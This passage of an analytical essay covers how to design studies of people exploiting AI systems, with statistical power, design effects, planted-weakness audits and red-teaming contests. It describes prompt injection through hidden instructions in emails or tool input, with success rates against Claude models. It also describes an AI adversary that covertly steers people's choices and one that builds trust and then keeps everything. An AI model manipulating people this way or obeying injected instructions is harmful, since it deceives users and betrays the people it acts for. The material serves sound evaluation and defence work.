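The AI adversary steered people toward a target square by controlling which rewards they saw. It placed the target's rewards where people were likely to find them. Once someone had settled on the target, it used up the other square's rewards while the person wasn't choosing that square. If someone tended to return to the target after one disappointing try elsewhere, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it. The 157 people chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

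These tricks depended on human habits. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. That adversary steered Q-learning to the target 73% of the time, but it steered the learner model built from people's choices to the target only 58% of the time.

In the second task, people pressed a key whenever they saw a common shape and had to hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the timing of the rare shapes, and it had no information about how the person was doing. It placed more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make errors. The 139 people tested made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. The researchers collected the random-order results first, so differences between the two groups could account for some of the gap.

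The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send any number of them to the adversary. The adversary received three times the amount sent and could return a share. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously early on, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a program that repaid at random.

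The method can serve a fair goal as well as a selfish one. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to make both sides' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap when it played against 155 people. For example, if a person sends 10 units, the adversary receives 30. If it returns 10 of those, both players end up with 20.

The task with the squares is a clear case of influence that bypasses people's reasoning, because the adversary offered no arguments and people could not reason about rewards they never saw. The investment game is a less clear case, because everyone could see that the other side was free to keep the money.

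In all three tasks, people faced an already trained adversary in a single session. With more sessions, they might have caught on, particularly to a trustee that kept everything in the last round. The adversary could also have learned from the additional data on their responses. The experiments don't show which side would have gained more from practice.

### When the AI's predictions keep failing

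An AI that neither argues nor adapts can also influence people. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, let people take either two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if an "AI" had predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise, though no algorithm made any predictions. The second box's contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid $1 more.

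In the first experiment, 41% of people took only the second box when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had set the contents. Those in the AI condition who took only the second box gave up a guaranteed dollar, apparently because they felt the AI already knew what they would do.

Naito and Shirado then had 201 people play five rounds and see the result of each. For one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so the second box was always empty and anyone who took it alone earned nothing. The share who took only the second box fell from round to round but was still 30.6% in the last.

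The researchers compare this with 15.3% among people who faced a random device in another experiment. The comparison is rough, because those people played only once and could have found $3 in the box. The AI's predictions came true whenever a person took both boxes, which may help explain why people's belief in its accuracy stayed steady across the rounds. Experience over five rounds weakened the AI's influence but did not remove it.

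### What each design can separate

How much these experiments can show depends on whether people responded to reasons or to manipulation, whether the AI changed their opinions or their actions, and whether any effect came from a stronger dose or from more time.

| Study | Reasons or manipulation | Opinion or action | Dose or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Partly: people met a model with or without instructions to manipulate | Measures both | One conversation |
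| Hackenburg and colleagues | Partly: counts accurate and inaccurate claims | Measures both, in separate experiments | One conversation per issue in each experiment, with a later check |
| Carrillo and colleagues | No | Opinion, and an imaginary donation | Four weeks, but no control group |
| Kirk and colleagues | No: varies warmth, not arguments | Mostly feelings and beliefs | Random doses, and changes over four weeks |
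| De Freitas and colleagues | Yes, for a few specific sentences | Action | 5 or 15 minutes of earlier chat |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Mostly: the adversary gives no arguments | Action | Many trials in one session |
| Naito and Shirado | No: the AI sends no persuasive message | Action | Five rounds |

None of these studies randomly assigned people to different numbers of conversations. Doing so would show whether influence builds up, as long as everyone answered the final questions the same amount of time after their last conversation. A study like this would also need to give some participants a model limited to accurate arguments and others a model free to manipulate. It would be difficult to run partly for ethical reasons, since weeks of deliberate manipulation could harm participants.

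## How many games or conversations are needed to find a weakness

The number of episodes a study needs depends on whether it aims to measure an average, such as how many chips a program wins per hand, or to catch a weakness that few people would find or that somebody finds only near the end. A study can measure an average precisely and still miss such a weakness. If its games were independent, the OpenAI Arena measured the human win rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. But the ten wins by a single team, the best evidence of a usable weakness, moved that rate by 0.14 points, which is within that margin.

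The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many. Catching a rare weakness depends more on how many different things people try than on the number of episodes.

### What Pluribus's steady results can support

Brown and Sandholm inferred from Pluribus's fairly steady results over 12 days that the professionals had found no weakness to exploit. The published standard error shows how large a decline the match could have revealed. It was 25 mbb/game over 10,000 hands, so the spread of a single hand was

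$$25\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=2{,}500\ \text{mbb}.$$

Now split the match into two halves of 5,000 hands. Each half has a standard error of $2{,}500/\sqrt{5{,}000}\approx 35$, and the difference between them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{35.4^2+35.4^2}\approx 50\ \text{mbb/game}.$$

By the usual convention, a drop in Pluribus's win rate between the first and second halves would have to reach 1.96 × 50 = 98 mbb/game to be statistically significant. Pluribus won 48 mbb/game overall, so even if it had won 96 in the first half and nothing in the second, losing its entire advantage, the drop would have fallen just short of significance.

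Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect the power of a study. For an 80% chance, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size. The table assumes that the drop happened exactly halfway through:

| True drop (mbb/game) | Chance of detecting it in 10,000 hands | Hands needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8% | 314,000 |
| 50 | 17% | 78,000 |
| 100 | 52% | 20,000 |
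| 150 | 85% | 8,700 |
| 200 | 98% | 4,900 |

A drop as large as Pluribus's whole winning margin would have gone undetected about five times in six. A weakness that the professionals found later in the match would have been even harder to detect. If they had cut its winnings by 100 mbb/game only in the last two days, someone who knew which days to compare would have had about a one in three chance of detecting the drop.

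If only one person had discovered a weakness, it would barely have shown in the match result. For example, if one of the 13 professionals had found one halfway through and won an extra 100 mbb from Pluribus in each of about 1,925 remaining hands, Pluribus's average for the match would have fallen by only 19 mbb/game, less than one standard error.

Daily results don't help much in telling whether anyone learned. A single day's win rate has a standard error of about 87 mbb/game, so it would vary widely from day to day even if nobody learned anything. Brown and Sandholm also plotted a running total, which looks smoother because each new day adds little to the results already counted.

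The table calculates power for drops of a chosen size. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, warn that calculating power after seeing the data adds nothing to the p value, which is a fair objection when the calculation starts from the effect a study found. A confidence range leads to the same conclusion as the table. Even if the two halves had been exactly level, the data would have been compatible with a true drop of up to 98 mbb/game.

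The steady results support a narrower claim than the published one. By the middle of the match, the professionals as a group probably had not learned to cut Pluribus's winnings by much more than 100 mbb/game.

### How far below an equal share were the Diplomacy experts?

Gray and colleagues gave no standard error for the two experts' 35 games against SearchBot. One way to estimate it is to borrow the spread from SearchBot's 116 anonymous games, where the standard error was 3.2 points. That implies a spread of $3.2\times\sqrt{116}\approx 34.5$ points per game, so for 35 games the standard error would be

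$$\frac{34.5}{\sqrt{35}}\approx 5.8\ \text{points}.$$

The experts scored 5.7%, 8.6 points below an equal share of 14.3%. That gap is about 1.5 standard errors, too small to rule out luck.

The borrowed spread may be too large, however. SearchBot's anonymous games produced a wide mix of scores, with 16 wins, 43 draws and 57 losses, while the experts scored zero in at least 30 of their 35 games. For an average of 5.7%, the largest possible spread comes from two outright wins and 33 zeros. Even with that spread, about 23 points, the standard error is 3.9 and the gap is 2.2 standard errors, which appears significant.

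But the smaller figure is misleading too, since the scores varied little partly because the experts rarely won. If their true chance of winning had been one in seven and no game ended in a draw, the spread would have been 35 points, almost exactly the borrowed value. They would still have won two or fewer of the 35 games about 11% of the time. With two wins in 35 games, an exact 95% range for their chance of winning is 0.7% to 19%. Draws would narrow this range, but without that adjustment its upper end is nearly 5 points above an equal share.

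The experts therefore probably did worse than a seventh copy of SearchBot would have, but 35 games are too few to be sure. If the borrowed spread applies here, a study would need about 370 games to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points.

### What a run of failures leaves open

Sometimes nobody succeeds at all. If each attempt has the same probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ fail is $(1-p)^n$. For 35 attempts, the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with complete failure comes from setting that chance to 5%:

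$$(1-p)^{35}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/35}\approx 0.082.$$

If the true success rate were above about 8%, the chance of at least one success in 35 attempts would have been more than 95%. When no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, drug researchers estimate the upper limit on its rate as roughly $3/n$, a shortcut called the rule of three. Here it gives 8.6%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that allows other levels of confidence. At 99% confidence, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 raises the limit for 35 attempts to 12%.

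The experts who played SearchBot scored as France but not in any of their 30 games as the other six powers. That result is consistent with a true scoring rate of up to 9.5% across those six powers. They played only five games as each one, so the limit for any single power is 45%. A weakness that worked nearly half the time for someone playing Turkey could have gone unseen.

DORA, a program for two-player Diplomacy, won all 13 of its official games as Austria. Bakhtin and colleagues report this as 100% with a standard error of zero, but point out that the true spread is larger and cannot be estimated from identical results. By the calculation above, its opponents' true win rate in such games could be as high as 21%. That limit applies only to similar people playing in similar ways. Adversaries trained against DORA won far more often because they used different methods.

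*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to studies of whether people can exploit an AI. In the Pluribus match, one person could have succeeded without it showing up in the results, so the lack of a visible success is weaker evidence than 13 recorded failures would be.

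A system with a low upper limit on its success rate for attacks may also still be exploitable if people can make many attempts. Before the first person persuaded Freysa to release its money, 481 messages had failed. At that point, the upper limit on the success rate was about 0.6% per message. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once.

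### Why the number of people often matters more

These calculations treat attempts as independent, but attempts by the same person rarely are. Someone who has found a method that works can use it in game after game, while someone with the wrong idea may keep failing for the same reason. Messages in one conversation are even more closely linked, since each depends on what came before. The journalist who sent Claudius more than 140 messages made one long attempt, or perhaps a few.

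The design effect measures how much information this dependence costs:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of episodes per person, and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between people. Dividing the total number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would give the same information. *The Kids FACE FEARS Pragmatic Randomized Trial*, a study of treatments for childhood anxiety, planned four measurements per child and assumed a correlation of 0.5. The design effect was therefore 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the trial needed a sample 2.5 times as large as it would have needed if each child's measurements were independent.

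Suppose researchers can afford 1,000 conversations in which people try to talk a model into a bad deal, and $\rho$ is 0.2:

| People | Conversations each | Design effect | Equivalent independent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20.8 | 48 |
| 50 | 20 | 4.8 | 208 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

With ten people, extra conversations would never raise the last figure above 10/0.2 = 50. Adding an eleventh person would help more than any number of further conversations by the first ten.

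Luck with the cards swamps the differences between poker players, so the correlation between hands played by the same person is tiny, but it still matters when each person plays thousands of hands. In the DeepStack match, the margins of error after AIVAT imply a spread of about 3,300 mbb per hand. If professionals' true results typically differed by 200 mbb per hand, the correlation would be below 0.004. Over 3,000 hands each, the design effect would still be about 12, so each player's hands would provide only as much information as about 250 independent ones.

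The correction is needed to estimate how the AI would do against other people, but counting hands is reasonable for judging whether Pluribus beat the particular people it faced. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson lost an average of 32 mbb/game to five copies of Pluribus, with a standard error of 15. As a sample of professionals in general, however, they provide only two observations, losses of 40 and 25. With only two values, the standard 95% range for the average runs from a human win of about 63 mbb/game to a loss of about 128.

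If two experts each settle on one approach and neither finds a weakness, the sample size is two, however many games they played. The 95% upper confidence limit is then $1-0.05^{1/2}$, so up to 78% of similar experts might have found a weakness. If 13 people all fail, the limit is 21%, and if 100 all fail, it is 3%.

Researchers who test language models on fixed questions have the same problem when several questions concern one passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such corrections, reports that researchers still largely publish scores without error bars.

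Some weaknesses take practice to find, so dividing a fixed number of games among more people is not always better. If each person has a probability $q$ of finding a weakness within the episodes allowed, the chance that at least one of $k$ people working separately finds it is $1-(1-q)^k$. With 5,000 games in total, 500 people could play ten each. If 1% of people would find the weakness within ten games, the chance that at least one of the 500 finds it is 99.3%. If nobody can find it in fewer than 100 games, those 500 people have no chance. Ten people playing 500 games each would have an 89% chance if each had a 20% probability of finding it. The average team in the OpenAI Arena played only 2.3 games, so the event was better suited to weaknesses that people could find quickly.

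### Reducing luck and deciding when to stop

Methods such as AIVAT subtract some of the luck from each result, which makes the same number of episodes more informative. In the Pluribus match, AIVAT cut the standard error to 25, from the 88 that Kim and Sandholm report for the raw results. Playing about 12 times as many hands would have had the same effect. For DeepStack, the margin of error fell from 220 to 40, equivalent to playing about 30 times as many hands. Bakhtin and colleagues used a simpler correction on DORA's games as France, which reduced the standard error from 12 points to 7, equivalent to playing nearly three times as many games.

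These methods help with the first task much more than the second. They can make a decline easier to see once people have found a weakness, but they do not give testers new ideas or make up for having few testers.

Researchers also need to decide in advance when to stop. Suppose they check the results after each tenth of the games and stop as soon as one check crosses the usual 5% threshold. If there is no real difference, they will still report one about 19% of the time. They can prevent this by fixing the number of games before the study begins, or by planning the checks and using a stricter threshold for each. With ten checks, a threshold of 0.5% each time keeps the overall risk of a false finding below 5%. A fixed length also prevents developers from ending a test while their AI is ahead and its opponents are still learning.

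A published plan should also specify the comparison that will test for a decline, such as the last quarter of the match against the first, and set AIVAT's value estimates in advance.

### The best tester as well as the average

An average can hide how well the most skilled person did against an AI. Moravčík and colleagues estimate that the eleven players who completed 3,000 hands against DeepStack lost an average of 394 mbb/game, while the best of them lost 70. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports signs that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of a public contest to attack AI agents. If one person can teach a method to others, the best result is a better guide to the danger than the average.

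The best result in a group is the one most likely to owe something to luck. If all eleven players who faced DeepStack had been equally good, the luckiest would typically have appeared about 100 mbb/game better than he was. The actual gap between the best player and the average was 324, so most of it probably reflects real differences between players. Luck can explain much more in smaller samples. It could account for one possible weakness in SearchBot, the experts' 40% score against it as France, which would take only two wins in five games. Even if the experts' true chance of winning had been one in seven with every power, they would have won two or more games with at least one of the seven powers about two times in three.

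The remedy is to treat the best result as a lead and test it again with new games. The experts could have played 25 more games as France, with a rule set beforehand that eight or more wins would confirm a weakness. If their true win rate were 40%, they would pass about 85% of the time. If it were one in seven, they would pass only about 2% of the time. This takes far fewer games than the 370 needed to detect a small average gain, because the experts would be looking for a large effect with one country that earlier games had already singled out.

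## Practice, order of play and testing one person at a time

More games and more people make a result more precise, but they don't explain why scores changed during a study. People who play the same AI many times may learn its habits, but they may also get better at the game in general or get tired, and the AI itself may change. A short study can end before anyone finds a weakness. Scores can also improve over a long study for reasons that have little to do with the AI's weaknesses.

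### What a change in scores can mean

In *What Lies Beneath* (2023), people tried to tell apart the AI models behind an image-search tool and did not improve over seven trials. Perhaps people can't learn to do this, or seven trials were too few. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility and suggest that longer use might help.

Longer studies have a different problem, because people also get better at the game with practice. Suppose people play 50 games against an AI, scoring 10% in the first ten and 25% in the last ten. To find out how much of the 15-point rise came from learning about this AI, researchers could have a second group play 40 games against other opponents and then ten against the AI. If the second group scores 20% against the AI, about ten of the 15 points came from general practice and the other five from learning about the AI.

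Fatigue can also hide learning. If people gain 5 points by learning but lose 5 because they are tired, their scores stay level. This could have happened to Pluribus's opponents, since its results stayed steady over 12 days of poker.

Changes in playing conditions can also look like effects of practice. In Bakhtin and colleagues' tournament for Diplodocus, a contractor ended roughly the first 80 of the 200 games too early, so comparing early games with late ones would confuse the effect of practice with that of game length. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games with Cicero, people played France 14 times but England only five. France is the easiest power to play, so someone who got it in a later game could appear to have improved.

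Changes to the AI may be the hardest to notice. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of how language models affect people's performance. They classed only one of the nine problems they identified as specific to language models: a company may update the model or change its safety filters during the study. If a tester's trick then stops working, the tester can't tell whether the company fixed a weakness or the earlier success was luck.

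Paskov and colleagues list versioned snapshots, which are fixed copies of a model, as one remedy. A study of exploitation would also have to freeze the instructions, filters and tools around the model, since any of them may contain a weakness.

### The order of opponents in the SearchBot test

As each power, the two Diplomacy experts played five games against DipNet, then five against the blueprint and finally five against SearchBot. So they had played ten games as a given power before using it against SearchBot, and five of those were against the blueprint, on which SearchBot is built.

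If this practice helped, experts without it would have scored even less than 5.7% against SearchBot, which strengthens the finding that SearchBot was the hardest of the three to beat. In many studies with a fixed order, practice instead favours the product being tested. In *Adapting Software Quality Models* (2013), for example, participants did one task with a familiar tool and then another with a new one. The researchers warn that what participants learned in the first task may have improved their performance on the second.

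But playing SearchBot last could also have lowered the experts' scores. They may have been tired, especially since SearchBot took about two minutes per turn. They may also have kept habits that worked against the earlier bots, such as risky attacks that an imitation network fails to counter.

Games between programs help to settle part of this, because a frozen program doesn't tire or form habits. Gray and colleagues also had a single copy of the blueprint play against six copies of other bots. The blueprint and DipNet were on a less random setting than in the experts' games:

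| Six copies of | Experts' score | Score of a single blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% | 20.2% |
| The blueprint | 22.5% | 14.3% (an equal share, by definition) |
| SearchBot | 5.7% | 0.9% |

The blueprint's scores ranked the opponents in the same order as the experts' scores did, so SearchBot would probably have been the experts' hardest opponent whenever they met it. It is less certain whether they could have exploited it. They scored 5.7% against it, and playing it last would have had to lower their score by 8.6 percentage points to explain the whole gap from an equal share.

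Counterbalancing, or varying the order of opponents, would show how large the order effect was. Let $D$ be the true difference between the experts' scores against SearchBot and DipNet, and let $P$ be the effect of meeting an opponent last instead of first. The observed gap between the two scores is then

$$D+P \ \text{ with SearchBot last},\qquad D-P \ \text{ with SearchBot first}.$$

The average of the two gaps is $D$, and half the difference between them is $P$. With SearchBot last, the experts' gap was 5.7 − 39.1 = −33.4 points. Suppose similar experts had played the bots in reverse order and scored 12% against SearchBot and 36% against DipNet, a gap of −24 points. Then $D$ would be −28.7 and $P$ would be −4.7, meaning that playing a bot last lowered the experts' score against it by 4.7 points. If the gap in reverse order had been wider than 33.4 points, $P$ would have been positive, meaning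 that practice helped more than fatigue and old habits hurt.

Gray and colleagues could have varied the order without adding games or players. Three bots can appear in six orders, so the experts could have used a different order with each of six powers and a random one with the seventh. A week's rest before the last bot, for some of the powers, would also have helped to separate fatigue from habits, because fatigue should fade in a week and habits should mostly remain.

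The calculation assumes that the order effect is the same size in both directions, which may be wrong. Playing the blueprint first might help people against SearchBot more than playing SearchBot first helps them against the blueprint, because SearchBot adds a search that the blueprint lacks. Comparing people only on the first bot they played would avoid this problem, but it would require many more than two experts.

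### What one person against six copies can measure

The single-human setting matches the formula for exploitability, in which only one player departs from the policy. One practical reason Gray and colleagues studied this case is that people may copy a strong bot's style until most players use it, and someone who knows its weaknesses could then profit. The format would also suit a market where most firms use the same pricing program and one competitor does not.

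Testing one person against six copies of an AI is a poorer guide to how the AI would fare among different kinds of players. SearchBot sometimes kept attacking players whose help it needed to stop a leader. Six copies all share this flaw, so a person who gets ahead of them may meet little organised resistance. In a game with one SearchBot and several people, the others might stop the leader without SearchBot's help. A person could therefore gain more from this weakness against six copies than in a mixed game.

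DORA's results suggest that testing one person among identical copies of an AI can also make the AI look harder to exploit, because the copies share conventions that a newcomer lacks. Gray and colleagues found that separate runs of SearchBot's search produced compatible plans. When Bakhtin and colleagues put one DORA among six copies from another training run, it scored 7.5%. In the reverse arrangement, the single player scored 3.2%.

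Unfamiliar conventions are a less likely explanation for the experts' low score against SearchBot. Bakhtin and colleagues retrained SearchBot with a different type of network, and one copy of the retrained version scored 13.9% against six copies of the original, almost an equal share. Both versions had learned from human games, so they probably shared human conventions, many of which the experts should have known too.

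Researchers could measure what several people can do together by seating more of them at the table. If $k$ people play against $7-k$ copies and win a combined share $S_k$, their joint gain is

$$G_k=S_k-\frac{k}{7}.$$

Two people who win 40% between them have gained 40 − 28.6 = 11.4 percentage points. If one person alone gains nothing, that gain is evidence that people benefit from teaming up.

The formula is not enough when six people play against one AI, because six players acting together could eliminate almost anybody. The researchers would need to put a strong human player in the AI's seat in some games, tell the other six to attack that seat as well, and compare how long the human and the AI survived.

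Wongkamjan and colleagues came closer than Gray and colleagues to testing people as a team. Each game had two to four people, with copies of Cicero in the other seats. But each person played to win alone, so the games don't show what a committed team could have achieved.

People can also help one another without playing together, by sharing what they find. In most trials this is a problem because it spreads the effect of one condition to people in another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of random assignment to match how participants affect one another, for example by assigning whole groups. In a study of exploitation, sharing is also worth measuring, since the users of a real system talk to each other. Researchers can assign some groups to share notes and other people to work alone. Each sharing group then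 counts as one observation, whatever its size.

### Who the testers are and what they know

A study that recruits only champions may miss weaknesses that a less skilled but more inventive tester would find. Luring the Dota 2 bot's creeps away, for example, took an unusual idea more than expert play. But Kellin Pelrine needed his knowledge of Go to adapt the ring attack to other programs. A strong player paired with someone experienced in breaking software would find a wider range of weaknesses.

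Training can supply some of the missing skill. Most of the people interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI safety tests, thought participants should be trained in AI tools, or already know them, when the aim is to find the most that an AI makes possible. The standard also cautions that training can distort the results. For instance, testers who have just learned five known tricks may try those five and little else. Training a random half of the testers would show whether it helps.

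Testers also need to know which opponent is the AI, which the players in Cicero's anonymous league did not know. Researchers can still blind testers to facts that might change how hard they try, such as whether the version they are playing has a known weakness.

Participants' expectations can affect results even when nothing is hidden from them. Paskov and colleagues list these expectancy effects among the problems the experts raised. DORA's developers told the players they invited that they thought the bot "might be superhuman". This may have discouraged some people and motivated others, but the results can't show which effect it had because the statement was part of the standard invitation. The invitation also proposed ten official games each, but the five players completed only 26 in total. If some stopped because they were losing, they gave up before they had time to improve.

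Pay affects which ideas people are willing to try. Wongkamjan and colleagues paid players at least $70 for a game of about three hours. That is a good reason to take part, but not necessarily to try a strange plan that will probably fail. A tester looking for weaknesses has to lose many games on purpose. Hourly pay would cover that time, and a bonus for any method another tester can repeat would reward discoveries rather than luck. Sharing the bonus among everyone who contributed would give people less reason to keep a promising idea to themselves.

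The final choice is what testers may inspect between episodes. Testers who rely only on memory are like casual users, so if they fail to exploit the AI, a determined opponent might still succeed. Full records let testers check whether the AI really has a habit they suspect. A private copy of the AI lets them try an idea hundreds of times before using it, which brings them closer to a trained adversary. DORA's opponents could practise as much as they liked, but the published results cover only the official games. Recording the practice games too would have shown how much people practised and whether they were improving.

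Testers should have the same access to the AI as a real opponent would. If anyone can download the AI, a test that only lets people play it online is too weak.

### Planting a weakness to test the testers

When testers find nothing, either the AI has no weakness within their reach or they did not search well enough. Researchers can tell which by giving some testers a copy of the AI with a deliberate weakness of known size. For example, a copy of a Diplomacy bot might leave one province undefended every autumn. The researchers would first measure the size of this weakness by how much a program that knows about it can gain.

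Suppose they consider it equally likely that the real AI does or does not have a weakness of a similar kind. If planted weaknesses show that the study would catch such a weakness 80% of the time, then finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5}\approx 17\%.$$

If the study would catch it only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 47%.

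People may overlook planted weaknesses more often than researchers expect. In Cross and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors study, all the bots followed rules the researchers had chosen, yet people did no better than guessing against one of them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team searched five AI models for planted flaws and judged only one correctly in the first phase.

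A planted weakness is useful only if it resembles the ones an AI might have naturally. Researchers tend to plant flaws simple enough to describe in a sentence, and these may be easier to find than natural ones. An older version of the same AI is more realistic if it has a known weakness that its developers have since repaired. The early version of DORA that overlooked two replies among more than four million would have been a good choice. Most Go experts who might take part have probably heard of KataGo's vulnerability to ring attacks, so it would be a poor choice.

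Testers can also report weaknesses that don't exist, particularly if they know that some copies of the AI have one, so every reported method must be tested in new games.

### A design that separates these effects

The following study would run for four weeks with 150 people, assigned at random to five groups of 30. Each group would include strong players and people experienced at breaking systems. The AI would not change during the study, and only games in the fourth week would count towards the scores.

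| Group | First three weeks | Fourth week |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | No games | The AI |
| Practised at the game | Other opponents | The AI |
| Experienced with the AI | The AI, working alone | The AI |
| Sharing notes | The AI, in six teams of five | The AI |
| Planted weakness | A copy with a planted weakness, working alone | The same copy |

All testers would know they were facing an AI. Neither they nor the staff who dealt with them would know which copy had the planted weakness. All testers would receive the same hourly pay, the same bonus offer and access to the records of their own games.

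Comparing the fresh group with the group that had practised the game would show the effect of general practice, minus any effect of fatigue. Comparing the practised group with the group experienced with the AI would show what the experienced group had learned about this AI in particular. The only planned difference between the experienced group and the teams would be that the teams shared notes, although the teams would provide only six independent observations.

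With three comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 14%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would cut that chance to about 1.5% but make small effects harder to detect.

Each person in these groups plays against only one version of the AI, so the order of opponents can't affect the comparison between the real AI and the planted copy. If the researchers wanted to test several AIs on the same people, they would need to vary the order. To test people acting together, they could add games in which two or three members of a team sit at the same table.

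Suppose that 24 of the 30 people with the planted copy find its weakness, and that none of the 30 who work alone against the real AI finds one. These results would imply that between about 61% and 92% of similar people would find the planted weakness, and that at most about 10% could find one in the real AI under these conditions. If nobody found the planted weakness either, the failure to find one in the real AI would be almost worthless as evidence.

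## What carries over from these studies to systems in use

Even a well-designed study shows only what people achieved under its own conditions. A system that is open to the public faces different conditions, and they don't all push the risk in the same direction:

| Condition | In most studies | In public use | Likely effect on successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trying | From two experts to a few thousand volunteers | Anyone with access, though few users mean harm | More |
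| Time | Hours to a few weeks | Months or years | More |
| Stakes | Fixed pay, a bonus or a prize | Whatever the system controls, set against the risk of punishment | Depends on the target |
| Shared knowledge | Little, unless the design allows it | Anyone can publish a method | More |
| Software help | Usually none | Attackers can automate their attempts | More |
| Updates | Ideally none | The developer can change the system at any time | Fewer, if the changes work |
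| Noticing success | Researchers score every episode | The attacker may not see the result, and the operator may not either | Slows both attackers and repairs |

Public contests come closer to real use than laboratory studies do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts, an average of about 900 each, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded.

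Contests still differ from real attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a contest in which participants saw how the agent responded and could revise an attack repeatedly before asking for a verdict. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email usually can't see how the agent responds. But the organisers also gave the models different false names for each participant, which made it harder for participants to pool knowledge about any one model.

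### A small chance, repeated

An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.999³⁵) of working at least once in 35 attempts, the number of games the Diplomacy experts played against SearchBot. In 100,000 attempts, it should work about 100 times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. They point out that a test typically uses hundreds or thousands of prompts, whereas models in use process billions a day. Their method starts by estimating $p_i$, the probability that prompt $i$ produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it did not do so on the first try. If somebody sends $n$ prompts once each, the chance of at least one failure is

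$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

A few prompts often account for much of this risk, so the method tracks how the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works with probability $10^{-4}$ and the best of 1,000 with probability $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from −4 to −3. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Two more steps bring it to about −1.7, so the best of 100,000 prompts should work about 2% of the time.

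When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts are useful as a warning, but the method assumes that prompts in use resemble those in the test. The simulated attackers also did not adapt, so the forecasts account for more attempts but not for new methods of attack.

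Repeated attempts on one target also fall short of what simple multiplication suggests. The best published figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. They come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat's report on Claude Opus 4.6, and from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The last column shows what would have happened if every attempt had had the same independent chance of success:

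| Model and test | Success per attempt | At least one success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 attempts | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Fable 5.1 writing code, no extra safeguards | 9.3% | 78% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Fable 5.1 writing code, extra safeguards | 2.1% | 45% after 200 | 98% |

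Attackers succeed quickly against some targets and then stall, because nothing they try works on the others. At least one of the first ten attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded 33.6% of the time, close to the 38% expected if attempts were independent, but the next 90 raised the success rate much less than independent attempts would have.

An attacker may gain more by trying many targets than by persisting with one. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could affect every vulnerable agent that summarises it.

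Measuring success per attempt can also make a defence look more effective than it is. The extra safeguards on Fable 5.1, including software that checks incoming material for hidden instructions, cut the success rate per attempt by 78%. But they cut the number of coding scenarios that the attacker broke at least once by only 42%, from 31 of 40 to 18.

### When somebody publishes a method

A rare success matters much more once other people can copy it. If one attempt in 1,000 discovers an attack that works half the time for anyone who knows it, the next 1,000 attempts by people who know it will produce about 500 successes instead of one. Go players missed the ring attack on KataGo for years, then used it against several programs after researchers described it.

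The contest with 1.8 million attempts shows something similar. When researchers reused selected attacks from the contest, one attempt per behaviour produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours they tested. With ten attempts per behaviour, the figure approached 100% for most models. These percentages count behaviours, so they are not directly comparable with the 3.4% of attempts that succeeded during the contest. The selected attacks also worked on models that were not in the contest, so the participants had found weaknesses that different companies' models share.

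### What holds attackers back

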